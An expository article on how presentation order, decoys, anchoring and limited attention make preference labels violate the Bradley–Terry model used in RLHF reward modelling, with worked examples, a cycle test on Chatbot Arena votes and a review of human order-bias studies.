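# How presentation order, decoys and anchors break the Bradley–Terry model of preference

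## What the Bradley–Terry model assumes about a comparison

The Bradley–Terry model is a statistical model that gives every item one number and predicts how often one item beats another from the difference between their numbers. The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published it in 1928 for rating chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, as Hamilton, Tawn and Firth recount in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). AI companies now use it to turn choices between two chatbot answers into scores, and then train the chatbot to earn higher scores. But the people who make those choices, and the language models that often stand in for them, also react to which answer comes first, what else is on the screen and what they have just read. Changes in a choice caused by something other than the worth of the two answers are called context effects, and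 the model has no term for them.

The training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect preference data and fit a reward model to it. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its responses earn more reward.

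To create a preference label, an annotator reads a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Some interfaces also have the annotator rate how much better it is. Annotators for early versions of Anthropic's Claude used an eight-point scale with no neutral middle, while other interfaces allow ties. According to Lambert's lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone reduces the labels to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards most of this detail.

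A reward model is a neural network that scores a response. It is usually a language model with one small added layer, which converts the network's internal state at the last word of the response into a single number. The network reads the prompt and one response at a time. Training pushes the score of the chosen response above that of the rejected one, using a formula taken directly from Bradley and Terry. Lambert reports that most preference tuning still works this way.

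An LLM judge is a language model that scores responses or chooses between them. Judges are much cheaper than people, and researchers can use them in bulk. In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, presenting the responses in both orders.

### The formula

Write $r_A$ and $r_B$ for the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The model says that a judge chooses A over B with probability

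$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

where $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The formula is easier to reason about in log-odds. The odds on A are the probability of choosing A divided by the probability of choosing B, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In those units the whole model is a subtraction:

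$$\log \frac{P(A \text{ over } B)}{P(B \text{ over } A)} = r_A - r_B = \Delta$$

Δ is the reward gap. If A has a reward of 3.4 and B a reward of 2.0, the gap is 1.4, so the odds in A's favor are $e^{1.4}$, or about four to one, and A should win about 80% of the time. Adding ten to both rewards doesn't change this prediction, because it depends only on the gap. Chess ratings use the same scale in smaller units. One unit of log-odds is about 174 rating points, by the conversion in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (Glickman, 2025).

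### Four requirements hidden in the formula

The difference $r_A - r_B$ does not depend on which response the judge read first. If A and B trade places on the screen, the difference is still 1.4, so under the model A must still win 80% of the time. A position effect violates this requirement. For example, a judge might prefer the left-hand answer to a tax question both before and after the two answers swap sides.

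The formula also ignores whatever else the judge could have picked. The psychologist Duncan Luce made a principle of this in the late 1950s. Luce's choice axiom treats a choice as if it happened in two stages. Take a set of options $S$ and a smaller set $T$ inside it that contains option $a$. Then

$$p(a, S) = p(a, T) \cdot p(T, S)$$

Under the axiom, the chance of choosing $a$ from all the options equals the chance that the choice falls in the subset $T$, times the chance of choosing $a$ when only $T$ is available. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) shows that the axiom is equivalent to the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds of $a$ against $b$ are the same whatever else is available. If judges split 50%, 30% and 20% over three responses and the third is removed, the first two must get 62.5% and 37.5%, because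 the odds between them must stay at five to three.

Real choices depart from this in several documented ways, and *DeepHalo* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the main ones. In the similarity effect, a new option takes its choices mostly from the option it resembles. If a reworded copy of answer A joins a choice between A and B, A loses votes while B keeps nearly all of its own. Gérard Debreu made an early objection of this kind to Luce. In the attraction effect, adding an inferior version of an option helps the original. If the new answer is a version of A with an obvious factual slip, clearly worse than A but not clearly worse than B, A gains on B. In the compromise effect, an option benefits from being in the middle of a range. For example, a medium-length answer does better against a short one once a very long answer is added.

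Alós-Ferrer and Mihm (2024) point out in *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* that Luce's axiom is vacuous for binary choice, so it places no restriction on a comparison between two responses. It starts to matter when annotators see several responses at once and developers split the resulting ranking into pairs.

Pairs have a constraint of their own, which is that each response brings the same single number to every comparison it enters. Log-odds must therefore add along a chain. If A beats B with log-odds of 1.4 (80%) and B beats C with log-odds of 0.6 (65%), then A must beat C with log-odds of 2.0, which is 88%. The statistician I. J. Good showed in 1955 that the reasoning also runs backwards, and Hamilton and colleagues go through the derivation: insist that log-odds add along every chain, and the Bradley–Terry model is the only one left. A short way to see it is to pick any response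 R as a reference point and define the reward of every other response as its log-odds against R. The log-odds of A over B are then those of A over R plus those of R over B, which is $r_A - r_B$. (Going round a closed chain, from A back to A, the log-odds must sum to zero, and this gives a test.)

This is a strong restriction. Ten responses make 45 pairs, and without the model each pair could have its own probability. The model replaces those 45 free numbers with nine. It can still work very well. *Paired Comparisons* (Bradley, 1982) analyses a taste test of four versions of one product in which nobody compared versions 3 and 4 directly, but both were compared with versions 1 and 2. Tasters preferred version 3 to version 1 by 39 to 15, and version 4 to version 1 by 34 to 23. Dividing the first odds by the second gives version 3 a 64% chance against version 4. The same calculation through version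 2 gives 61%, and the fitted model, which uses all the comparisons, gives 62%. Bradley found no reason to doubt the model here and reported that it usually fits data from food and consumer testing. Where it did not fit, one or more of the products often had a characteristic that the others lacked, which may have swayed the comparisons involving those products.

Chatbot answers differ from each other in far more ways than four versions of a food product do, so comparisons between them may be prone to this kind of failure, a pairing effect, in which the judge's criteria depend on which two responses are being compared. For instance, a judge may compare two answers that both contain code by whether the code runs, but compare an answer with code to one without by how friendly they sound. A single score for the answer with code may not fit both comparisons.

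Last, the model assumes that a judgment doesn't depend on what the judge saw beforehand. The formula has no term for an earlier score, answer or verdict, and the usual way of fitting it multiplies the probabilities of the separate judgments together, which treats them as independent. Anchoring violates this assumption. A judge that has just read that another grader gave B nine out of ten will tend to favour B, even though neither response has changed.

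A theorem in economics gives the conditions under which a person's preferences reduce to one utility number. Lambert judges that essentially none of these conditions hold in RLHF, since preferences drift, depend on framing and can be circular. That may well be right in principle, but the departures could still be small, and in Bradley's tasting data they were too small to detect.

### A term for position

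Statisticians worried about order long before anyone had a chatbot. In a tasting experiment one sample has to come first, and in chess one player has the white pieces. In 1977 Roger Davidson and Robert Beaver dealt with it by adding a constant to the log-odds. With $b$ for that constant, the position term, the model becomes

$$\text{log-odds of A over B} = \begin{cases} \Delta + b & \text{if A comes first} \\ \Delta - b & \text{if A comes second} \end{cases}$$

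A positive $b$ favours whichever response comes first, and a negative $b$ favours the second. Glickman restates the model for chess and writes $\alpha/2$ instead of $b$. Cai and colleagues apply the same equation to LLM judges and give each judge its own $b$.

Suppose two responses are equally good, so Δ is zero, and $b$ is 1. The response shown first wins with probability σ(1), or 73%. Swapping the order makes the other response win 73% of the time. In either order, the judge seems to have a fairly strong preference between equally good responses.

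Adding the constant to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor ($e^b$, or about 2.7 when $b$ is 1), and any value of the constant is allowed. The probabilities still depend on the two responses only through the gap between their rewards. An earlier proposal by Beaver and D. V. Gokhale instead added the constant to the worth of the response ($e^{r}$ in the fraction above). Bradley finds that version awkward because the constant has to stay within limits set by the worths, or probabilities fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

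The same $b$ can change the favourite in a close pair but not in a pair with a wide gap, because order changes the favourite only where $b$ is larger than the gap in absolute size. With the earlier gap of 1.4 and $b$ at 1, A wins 92% of the time from first place and 60% from second, so it remains the favourite in both orders.

The average of 92% and 60% is about 76%, not the 80% that the rewards imply. So showing each pair equally often in both orders, the standard precaution in experiments, doesn't quite restore the original model. Bradley noted in 1982 that neither way of modelling order makes such balancing "exactly right". Cai and colleagues similarly conclude that, for LLM judges, the averaged probabilities generally don't match any single set of Bradley–Terry scores when $b$ is not zero.

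A single constant for the order effect may be too simple. Glickman suspected that strong chess players benefit more from playing White than weak ones do, and examined 11,802 tournament games that had a winner. The log-odds of a win for White may have risen slightly with the players' average rating, but the evidence was inconclusive. Glickman's model lets the order effect vary with the players' strength. Position could likewise influence a judge of chatbot answers more on some questions than on others, and a single value of $b$ per judge would not capture that variation.

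### What a score can and cannot absorb

If a judge likes bulleted lists and gives any response that has one an extra 0.5 of log-odds, we can add 0.5 to that response's reward, because the list is part of the response. The log-odds are then still a difference between two numbers, and all four requirements hold. A reward model can learn this preference perfectly. A response's score can include any preference for a feature of that response in this way, whether or not it should.

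A reward model that reads one response at a time cannot represent a preference for a slot, because the slot is not part of the response. It gives the same text the same reward whether that text appears first or second, so no values of $r_A$ and $r_B$ yield a 73% preference for A in one order and 27% in the other. A score that the judge saw beforehand is also outside the response, so the model cannot represent its effect either.

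Pairing effects need slightly more care. Zhang and colleagues split the utility of an option into a part of its own and parts that come from the other options on offer. For two responses, let $v_A$ be A's own part and $v_A(B)$ the amount that B's presence adds to A. Then

$$\text{log-odds of A over B} = (v_A - v_B) + \big(v_A(B) - v_B(A)\big)$$

The second bracket is the context effect. The scores can absorb it only if it equals a number for A minus a number for B. If response B is so clumsy that it makes every rival look better by the same amount, the model can account for this by giving B a lower score. But if B makes one rival look better and has no effect on another, no single number for B is right in both comparisons.

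A slot preference can still be mistaken for a difference in reward. If A and B are the only responses in the data and A always comes first, $b$ and a higher reward for A produce the same choices, and more labels in that order cannot separate them. Cai and colleagues prove when the two can be separated. The comparisons must link all the responses, directly or through others, and the pattern of orders must be one that no set of scores could reproduce. Showing the judge a single pair in both orders meets the second condition.

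## What a Bradley–Terry fit recovers when those assumptions fail

Fitting software returns one score per response whether or not the labels obey the Bradley–Terry model. As labels accumulate, the scores converge to a limit, called the fitted reward. If the model is true, the fitted reward equals the true reward up to a constant added to every score. If context effects have distorted the choices, the scores still converge, but not to the true reward, and the fitting process produces no warning.

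A three-response example in Xing's *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows how far off the limit can be. Xing assumes that judges have limited attention. Some differences between responses are easy to notice, such as an answer that breaks off mid-sentence. Others take work, such as a wrong threshold in a fluent answer about tax. The reward gap therefore affects the choice only to the extent that the judge notices it in that particular pair:

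$$\text{log-odds of A over B} = \eta_{AB} + \beta_{AB}\,(R_A - R_B)$$

$R$ is the reward a judge would assign after taking in everything relevant. The attention multiplier $\beta_{AB}$ is zero or more and can differ from pair to pair. The default $\eta_{AB}$ is a leaning towards one response that doesn't depend on the reward gap. Xing motivates the equation with economists' work on costly attention but doesn't claim to derive it from that theory. If $\beta$ is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the equation is the Bradley–Terry model with the rewards rescaled.

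### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

Suppose A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, with no defaults. For some small positive ε, the judges' log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C, produced by attention multipliers of ε, ε/2 and 5ε. This could happen if B and C share a layout, so that C's wrong figure stands out next to B's right one, while A's different layout makes it harder to compare with either. Most judges still prefer the better response in every pair.

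Only gaps matter, so fix C's score at zero and write $x$ and $y$ for the scores of A and B. The fitted log-odds are then $x-y$, $x$ and $y$. Close to zero the logistic curve is almost a straight line, and maximum-likelihood fitting reduces to least squares. With equal numbers of labels on the three pairs, the fit minimises

$$(x-y-\varepsilon)^2 + (x-\varepsilon)^2 + (y-5\varepsilon)^2$$

Setting the two derivatives to zero gives $2x - y = 2\varepsilon$ and $2y - x = 4\varepsilon$. The solution is $x = \tfrac{8}{3}\varepsilon$ and $y = \tfrac{10}{3}\varepsilon$, so the fit ranks B above A.

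The reversal still occurs when ε isn't tiny. Xing reports it in the exact equations at ε = 0.4, where judges prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% and B to C 88%. Solving those equations gives A a score of about 0.98 and B about 1.11. The fitted model therefore predicts that B beats A 53% of the time, although judges prefer A 60% of the time.

Training can magnify even a gap of 0.12. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard formula for an ideally trained chatbot: training multiplies the original probability of each response by e raised to the power of its reward times a strength setting. At a strength of 10, B's probability grows about 3.4 times as much as A's.

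### What the fit throws away

The judges' log-odds around the loop from A to B to C and back to A are ε, 5ε and −ε, which sum to 5ε, but the Bradley–Terry model requires a sum of zero. Xing proves that one score per response can reproduce all the log-odds if and only if they sum to zero around every loop of compared pairs. When they do, a response's score is the sum of the log-odds along any path from it to a reference response.

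Since the example fails the test, the fit has to get rid of the 5ε. It does so by taking an equal share, 5/3 ε, off each step of the loop:

| Step | Judges' log-odds | Share removed | Fitted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | ε | 5/3 ε | −2/3 ε |
| B over C | 5ε | 5/3 ε | 10/3 ε |
| C over A | −ε | 5/3 ε | −8/3 ε |

The last column sums to zero and matches the gaps between the fitted scores. A led B by ε, which is less than the share removed, so A now trails B.

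Geometrically, the fit is a projection. It splits the log-odds into a part that scores can represent and a purely circular part, and keeps only the first. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, introduced this split to ranking and proposed the size of the circular part as a "certificate of reliability" for the result. They also noted that the inconsistency may be local. For example, diners might not agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, yet nearly all might put caviar and truffles above all three. Xing's example is somewhat similar, since the fit correctly puts C last and goes wrong only between the top two.

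The projection formula is an approximation for judgments near 50–50. Xing proves that when the log-odds are at most ε in absolute value, the error in the scores shrinks like ε³ as ε goes to zero. The straight-line approximation fails for lopsided pairs, but two related results hold at any odds.

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the fit minimises the KL divergence between the judges' choice probabilities and the model's, averaged over pairs in proportion to how often the dataset compares them. KL divergence measures how much worse the model's probabilities predict the judges' choices than the judges' true probabilities would. The Bradley–Terry model that minimises this average is called the projection of the judges' preferences. To check the result, they built artificial preferences that violate the Bradley–Terry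 model but have the same projection as a set that obeys it, and trained a small network on each. With 131,072 comparisons, the learned scores were about equally close to the projection in both cases, but the predicted choice probabilities were off by 6.6 percentage points on average where the model was false, against 2.8 where it was true. More data brought the scores closer to the projection, but it can't reduce the distance between the projection and the judges' real preferences.

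The other exact result is easier to use by hand. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024) prove that the fitted model gives each response the same average win rate against the sampled rivals as the judges did. As Halpern and colleagues set out, an unrestricted fit therefore ranks responses by average win rate, which voting theorists call the Borda score. At ε = 0.4, A wins 60% of its comparisons with each rival. B wins only 40% against A but 88% against C, for an average of 64%. The fit ranks B first because B beats C, a weak response, by a wide margin.

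This gives a rule for three items when each pair is compared equally often. If A beats each rival with probability $p$, and B beats C with probability $q$, then B ranks above A in the fit whenever $q > 3p - 1$. If $p$ is 60%, for example, $q$ must exceed 80%. If $p$ is above two-thirds, B cannot rank above A, however often it beats C.

Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, had already found this pattern in game ratings. In their example, the first of three players narrowly beats the other two, the second heavily beats the third, and Elo can rate the second player highest. This can happen without circular preferences, since the majorities in both examples agree on a single order. The sizes of the margins cause the error, and Xing adds a reason why human labels might have such margins.

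Whether B's promotion is an error depends on why judges prefer B to C 88% of the time. If the reason is that B is far better, ranking by average win rate is defensible, and Halpern and colleagues describe it as favouring broadly acceptable responses. In Xing's example the labels look the same, but the ranking is wrong because A is better by assumption and the large margin only reflects how visible C's flaw is next to B.

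Halpern and colleagues mention that many developers reduce several votes on a pair to a single majority label before fitting, which would happen to help here. The fit then ranks responses by the number of majority contests they win. A wins two, B one and C none, so the order is correct. But this method requires several votes per pair and discards all information about margins, including margins that reflect real differences in quality.

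### The answer depends on which pairs people compare

Suppose the dataset compares A with B $w$ times as often as each of the other two pairs. The first squared term in the sum above then gets a weight of $w$, and the same algebra gives

$$r_A - r_B = \varepsilon\,\frac{2w-4}{2w+1}$$

The judges behave identically throughout, but the fitted gap changes with $w$. At $w = 1$ it is −2/3 ε, as before. The two responses tie at $w = 2$, and A comes out ahead only when $w$ is above 2. With ten times as many A–B comparisons, the gap is 0.76ε, close to the judges' actual ε, because the fit now puts most of the discrepancy on the other two pairs.

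With no direct A–B comparisons, the gap is −4ε, the worst result, and the cycle test can't detect it. The remaining comparisons, A with C and B with C, form no loop, so scores of ε and 5ε fit them perfectly. Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that, for their tests on graded comparisons, data without loops always fit, so no violation can show up. A preference dataset with two responses to each prompt has no loops within any prompt, so a good fit to it is little evidence that the model is true.

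Munos and colleagues prove a general version of the sampling effect. If no set of scores reproduces the judges' preferences, changing how often each response enters the comparisons, without adding or removing any response, changes some of the fitted reward gaps. In their setup, a language model generates both responses in a pair. In Xing's example, if the model produces A and B equally often and preferences are close to even, the fit ranks B first whenever C makes up more than a fifth of the output. A reward model trained on one chatbot's responses can therefore differ from one trained on another's, even with the same judges and unlimited labels. Munos and colleagues argue for a model that takes both responses as input and predicts the preference directly, partly because it is essentially free of this dependence.

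A very small shift in sampling can change the learned ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) studies direct preference optimization (DPO), which applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the chatbot itself without a separate reward model. In one of its examples, raising one response's share of the data from 2% to 4% reverses the learned order of the other two, even with unlimited data. A model with too little flexibility can also be sensitive to sampling. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) trains a chatbot model with one adjustable number on three responses. The model ranks the best response first when each pair is compared ten times, but last when the three pairs are compared 5, 5 and 50 times.

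One remedy is to define the score so that it doesn't depend on how often each pair is sampled. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, estimate the choice probability for every pair and then project the log-odds with equal weight on each pair. This gives a leaderboard a stable target, but it doesn't make the target right. Equal weights are the $w = 1$ case, in which B beats A.

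### Defaults that become reward

The example had no defaults, but most context effects enter Xing's equation through the default term, $\eta$. As with pairing effects, scores can fully absorb a default only if the default equals a number assigned to one response minus a number assigned to the other.

A fixed bonus for length has the form $\eta_{AB} = d_A - d_B$. With equal attention $\beta$ on all pairs, the scores $\beta R_A + d_A$ reproduce the labels exactly, including the effect of the default, and every loop sums to zero. If A is better than B but B's default is larger by more than $\beta(R_A - R_B)$, B gets the higher fitted reward. Passing the cycle test therefore doesn't show that the scores measure quality.

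A default that depends on the pair generally keeps the log-odds around a loop from summing to zero. If A always appears before B, and both always appear before C, the position term adds $b$ to the log-odds of choosing the earlier item in each pair, so the loop from A to B to C and back to A sums to $b$. The fit discards the circular part of the default, but the rest still goes into the scores.

### Why more labels of the same kind don't separate them

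Xing shows that ordinary comparison labels do not contain enough information to separate the rewards from attention and defaults. Any rewards, even the reverse of the true ones, can fit the data with any attention multipliers. If each pair's default is set to the observed log-odds minus $\beta_{AB}(R_A - R_B)$, the equation reproduces every choice probability exactly.

For the three responses above, rewards of 0, 1 and 2 fit if every multiplier is ε and the defaults are 2ε, 3ε and 6ε. Even with defaults ruled out, any rewards that rank A above B above C fit, whether they are 2, 1 and 0 or 100, 1 and 0, because the multiplier can vary from pair to pair. A larger network or a million more labels would not rule out any of these explanations. Choosing between them requires an outside restriction, such as an assumption that attention is constant or an experiment that changes the presentation order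 while holding the responses fixed.

The difficulty is greatest when judges split evenly. A 50–50 split may mean that two responses are equally good, or that one contains a serious flaw nobody noticed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an even split always implies equal rewards. Xing considers an unnoticed flaw most plausible in safety-relevant comparisons, where a misleading answer may be hard to spot.

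Low attention also increases the number of labels needed, even when $\beta$ is known. The information each label gives about the reward gap falls with the square of $\beta$. Xing's lower bound implies that identifying the better of two responses, with at most a 5% chance of error, takes at least 324 labels when the gap is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.1, and at least 32,400 when $\beta$ is 0.01.

Measurements other than the choice might help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true gap, meaning how much closer one bar was than the other. The rate at which a participant's log-odds rose with the gap ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, so the same gap affected people very differently. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only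 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap. Response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. Average times fell from 2.2 seconds on ties to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Annotation platforms usually record decision times. Judging angles is very different from judging essays, though, and a slow decision about an essay could mean only that the essay is long.

### The cycle test on Chatbot Arena votes

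Xing also ran the cycle test on real preference data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between the answers of two language models. Here the test checks whether one score per model can explain the win rates. The public dataset has 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing dropped ties, kept pairs with at least 100 decisive votes and took the largest connected group, which left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 decisive votes.

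The cyclic share is the fraction of the total squared log-odds that comes from the circular part, with each pair weighted by its votes. Sampling noise alone makes this share positive. To estimate how large noise would make it, Xing fitted a Bradley–Terry model, simulated votes from it 2,000 times and recomputed the share each time. The simulated shares averaged 2.5%, and 95% of them were below 3.5%. The share in the real votes was 4.2% (p = 0.008), so the test rejects the hypothesis that a single score per model generated the win rates.

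The departure is small. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits per comparison relative to the observed win rates, and perhaps 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. For comparison, the cyclic share in the three-response example is 31%. No single loop of three models stands out, so the test doesn't identify a pair that the leaderboard ranks in the wrong order. The result weakens to p = 0.06 on the same pairs if ties count as half a win for each side, and it disappears if sparsely compared pairs are also included. Xing suggests that the many ties dilute the signal.

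Limited attention is only one possible cause. The votes pool many people and prompts, which can create loops even if every voter is perfectly consistent. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three people rank three responses as C, A, B; B, C, A; and A, B, C. Two-thirds of them prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C and two-thirds prefer C to A, so the log-odds around the loop sum to about 2.1. Pooling prompts can also create loops if one model is better at code and another at poetry. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) shows that a Bradley–Terry fit to such pooled data again ranks by average win rate, but the average now also covers hidden differences between voters. Xing acknowledges this problem and describes the Arena result as consistent with limited attention but not unique evidence for it. To separate the explanations, the same judges would have to judge the same responses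 repeatedly, with only the context changed.

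## Human annotators and the order of two responses

In the 1970s, the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson ran what looked like a consumer survey, asking 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They found by accident that people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, as they report in *Telling more than we can know* (1977). In *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects*, Nakajima, Kurokawa and Masutani give the full split from left to right as 12%, 17%, 31% and 40%, or 6, 9, 16 and 21 choices. Identical stockings have equal rewards, so Luce's rule predicts about 13 choices for each pair.

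Nobody mentioned position when the researchers asked people to explain their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered when asked directly. Asking annotators to write down their reasons, as some preference datasets do, is therefore unlikely to reveal an order effect.

It's less clear that an effect this large carries over to chatbot answers. Nisbett and Wilson guessed that shoppers wait to choose until they have seen everything, which favours whatever they see last. That could also happen to someone reading two answers in turn. But later studies disagree about the direction. In studies that Nakajima and colleagues review, one team found a preference for the right only when people were short of time, and shoppers in California mostly took items from the middle of the shelf. Nakajima and colleagues also counted purchases in Japanese supermarkets. Where a shop stocked the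 same product in two rows, shoppers took 738 items (54%) from the right and 620 from the left.

They suspect this depends a lot on which hand people use. In an earlier experiment, a blood-pressure cuff on one arm influenced which hand people used to pick items from a shelf. Those using the right hand took 62% of their items from the rightmost row, and those using the left hand took 63% from the leftmost. An annotator clicking a button doesn't reach across a shelf, so this part of the effect should mostly disappear.

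### A lean towards the second response

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a public Nvidia dataset in which human labels lean slightly towards the second response. Annotators read a prompt and two responses, and rated each response from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. They then said whether Response 1 or Response 2 was slightly better, better or much better, and gave a reason. They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Three to five annotators judged most pairs. The researchers averaged the three most similar verdicts on each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three differed widely.

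Response 2 won 41.6% of the remaining tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%. In the other 22%, the average rounded to zero. The difference is 5.1 percentage points, and 3.7 of those come from "slightly better" verdicts. With roughly 9,100 tasks, the gap is more than five standard errors from zero, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Wang and colleagues suggest two other explanations: stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or annotators may favour what they read last. The separate helpfulness ratings also favour Response 2, which scored higher in 39.3% of tasks, while Response 1 scored higher in 33.9%. Stronger models could explain this difference, but so could a recency effect, because the annotators had both responses in front of them when they gave the ratings.

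The count of wins can't distinguish a negative position term (b) from a real difference in reward, just as it can't when a pair is always shown in one order. Collecting more labels with the same arrangement of slots doesn't help.

Randomly choosing which response goes first separates the effect of order from differences in quality. If a coin flip decides the order, the quality gap between the first and second responses is as likely to be Δ as −Δ. Without an order effect, the two positions would then win equally often apart from chance, however unequal the models are. Any imbalance beyond chance therefore comes from order. Showing every pair in both orders achieves the same balance. If a study did neither, an analyst could adjust for which model wrote each response, but this removes only the differences in quality that the model's name predicts.

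If stronger models wrote more of the second responses, the extra wins reflect real quality and the reward model should learn from them. If annotators favored the second response because they read it last, the reward model learns to favor features that were more common in second responses, such as one model's style.

For a rough sense of scale, suppose order caused the whole gap. The second response won 53.3% of the tasks that had a winner, which corresponds to a b of about −0.13 if the pairs were evenly matched. (Order has less influence on lopsided pairs, so the real b would have to be larger in size. Averaging several verdicts amplifies a lean, which works in the other direction.) Now suppose one model's responses come second in a share $s$ of its comparisons with another model's. For close pairs, order then adds about

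$$(2s - 1) \times 0.13$$

to the fitted reward gap in that model's favour. If its responses always come second, they gain 0.13, or about 23 points on the chess scale. If they come second 60% of the time, they gain 0.026, and at 50% they gain nothing.

If everyone judging a pair sees it in the same order, a shared bias towards the second response makes them agree more, so high agreement between annotators does not rule out order bias. For example, the filtering in HelpSteer2-Preference raised a standard measure of agreement from 0.49 to 0.88, where 1 is perfect, but the remaining annotations could still share this bias.

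The successor dataset, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), reports low position bias because the average preference in each part of the data is small relative to its standard deviation. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since HelpSteer2-Preference had the 5.1-point gap even though its average was also less than 4% of the standard deviation. *HelpSteer3-Preference* names the same two possible causes for the lean it does find.

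### Experiments that control the order

Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested people directly as part of CoBBLEr, their benchmark in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*. They recruited 75 crowd workers for each bias they studied. In the order test, each worker judged 15 pairs of chatbot answers in both orders, making 30 choices. Workers saw instructions to open System A's answer first and then System B's. A choice counted as biased if the worker picked the same slot, A or B, in both orders.

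Koo and colleagues report a human order bias of 20%, the higher of the rates for the two slots. They conclude that people are biased too, though less than LLM judges on average. The 20% figure doesn't show this for order bias, because a worker who judged each pair in both orders by flipping a coin would pick the first slot twice on 25% of pairs and the second slot twice on another 25%. A rate of 20% for one slot could easily come from workers who were unsure and had no preference for either slot.

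The missing piece is the figure for the other slot. If the two judgments of a pair are independent, the model with a position term gives

$$\frac{P(\text{first slot both times})}{P(\text{second slot both times})} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta+b)\,\sigma(-\Delta+b)}{\sigma(-\Delta-b)\,\sigma(\Delta-b)} = e^{2b}$$

The reward gap cancels, so the ratio measures b directly, whatever mixture of close and lopsided pairs the workers saw. If both slots were at 20%, b is zero. If the other slot was at 10%, b is 0.35 in size, nearly three times the rough estimate from HelpSteer2-Preference. The published figure is compatible with both. (Independence is also doubtful, since each worker saw the same pair twice in one batch and may have remembered it.)

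Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, used a cleaner design in a different setting, an online shopping test built for AI agents. They gave the same task to 30 people, who each made 50 choices between two products shown in random order. People were 4 percentage points more likely to choose the product they viewed first, but this effect was not statistically significant. One of the AI agents showed an order effect of about 90 points.

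The nonsignificant result doesn't rule out an order effect. With 1,500 choices, the margin of error on that estimate is at least 5 points either way, so the data are compatible with both no effect and a 9-point preference for the first product. The same participants' responses to price (9.4 points) and customer ratings (5 points) weren't significant either, though shoppers presumably care about price. By a standard power calculation, detecting a 5-point gap four times out of five takes about 3,100 independent choices, more than either this study or the CoBBLEr test (2,250) had.

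The estimate also points towards the first option, while annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference leaned towards the second. Cherep and colleagues note that earlier studies of human shoppers found effects in both directions, including a preference of around 30% for the first of two items in some designs. The value of b for humans may therefore differ between tasks.

Two newer studies randomise the order of the two responses and report how often people chose each position, but neither gives a usable estimate of the order effect in humans. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time across 27,734 entries. This would be strong evidence against an order effect if the researchers randomised the order before people saw the responses. If they shuffled the pairs after people had labelled them, the figure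 would be near 50% even if every annotator had picked the second response. The paper says that positions are randomised "such that" people prefer the second response half the time, which better fits shuffling after labelling.

The other study, *PerSo* (2026), asked models and people to judge between two persuaders and randomised the display order. But in most of the cases given to human annotators, the correct answer happened to appear second, so *PerSo* warns against treating the human percentages as position bias. Randomisation balances the order only on average, so a small sample still needs checking.

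### When nothing changes

People also change their minds when nothing about the comparison has changed. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this with participants who compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries. One answer was written with access to personal information about them and the other without. Ten participants returned after three days and judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). The rate was 74% when they had called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

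This is a tiny sample, with a margin of error of at least 11 points on the overall figure. The scale also had an "about the same" option, and switching to it the second time counted as disagreement, so some of the 32% counted as disagreements are probably not reversals.

The Bradley–Terry model allows for this kind of inconsistency because it predicts probabilities rather than fixed choices. A person who independently chooses A with probability $p$ each time will make the same choice twice with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. Setting this to 68% gives a $p$ of 80%, or a reward gap of about 1.4. For the "much better" pairs $p$ is about 85%, and for the "slightly better" pairs about 71%. Some of the inconsistency is useful for fitting the model, since it shows which gaps are small.

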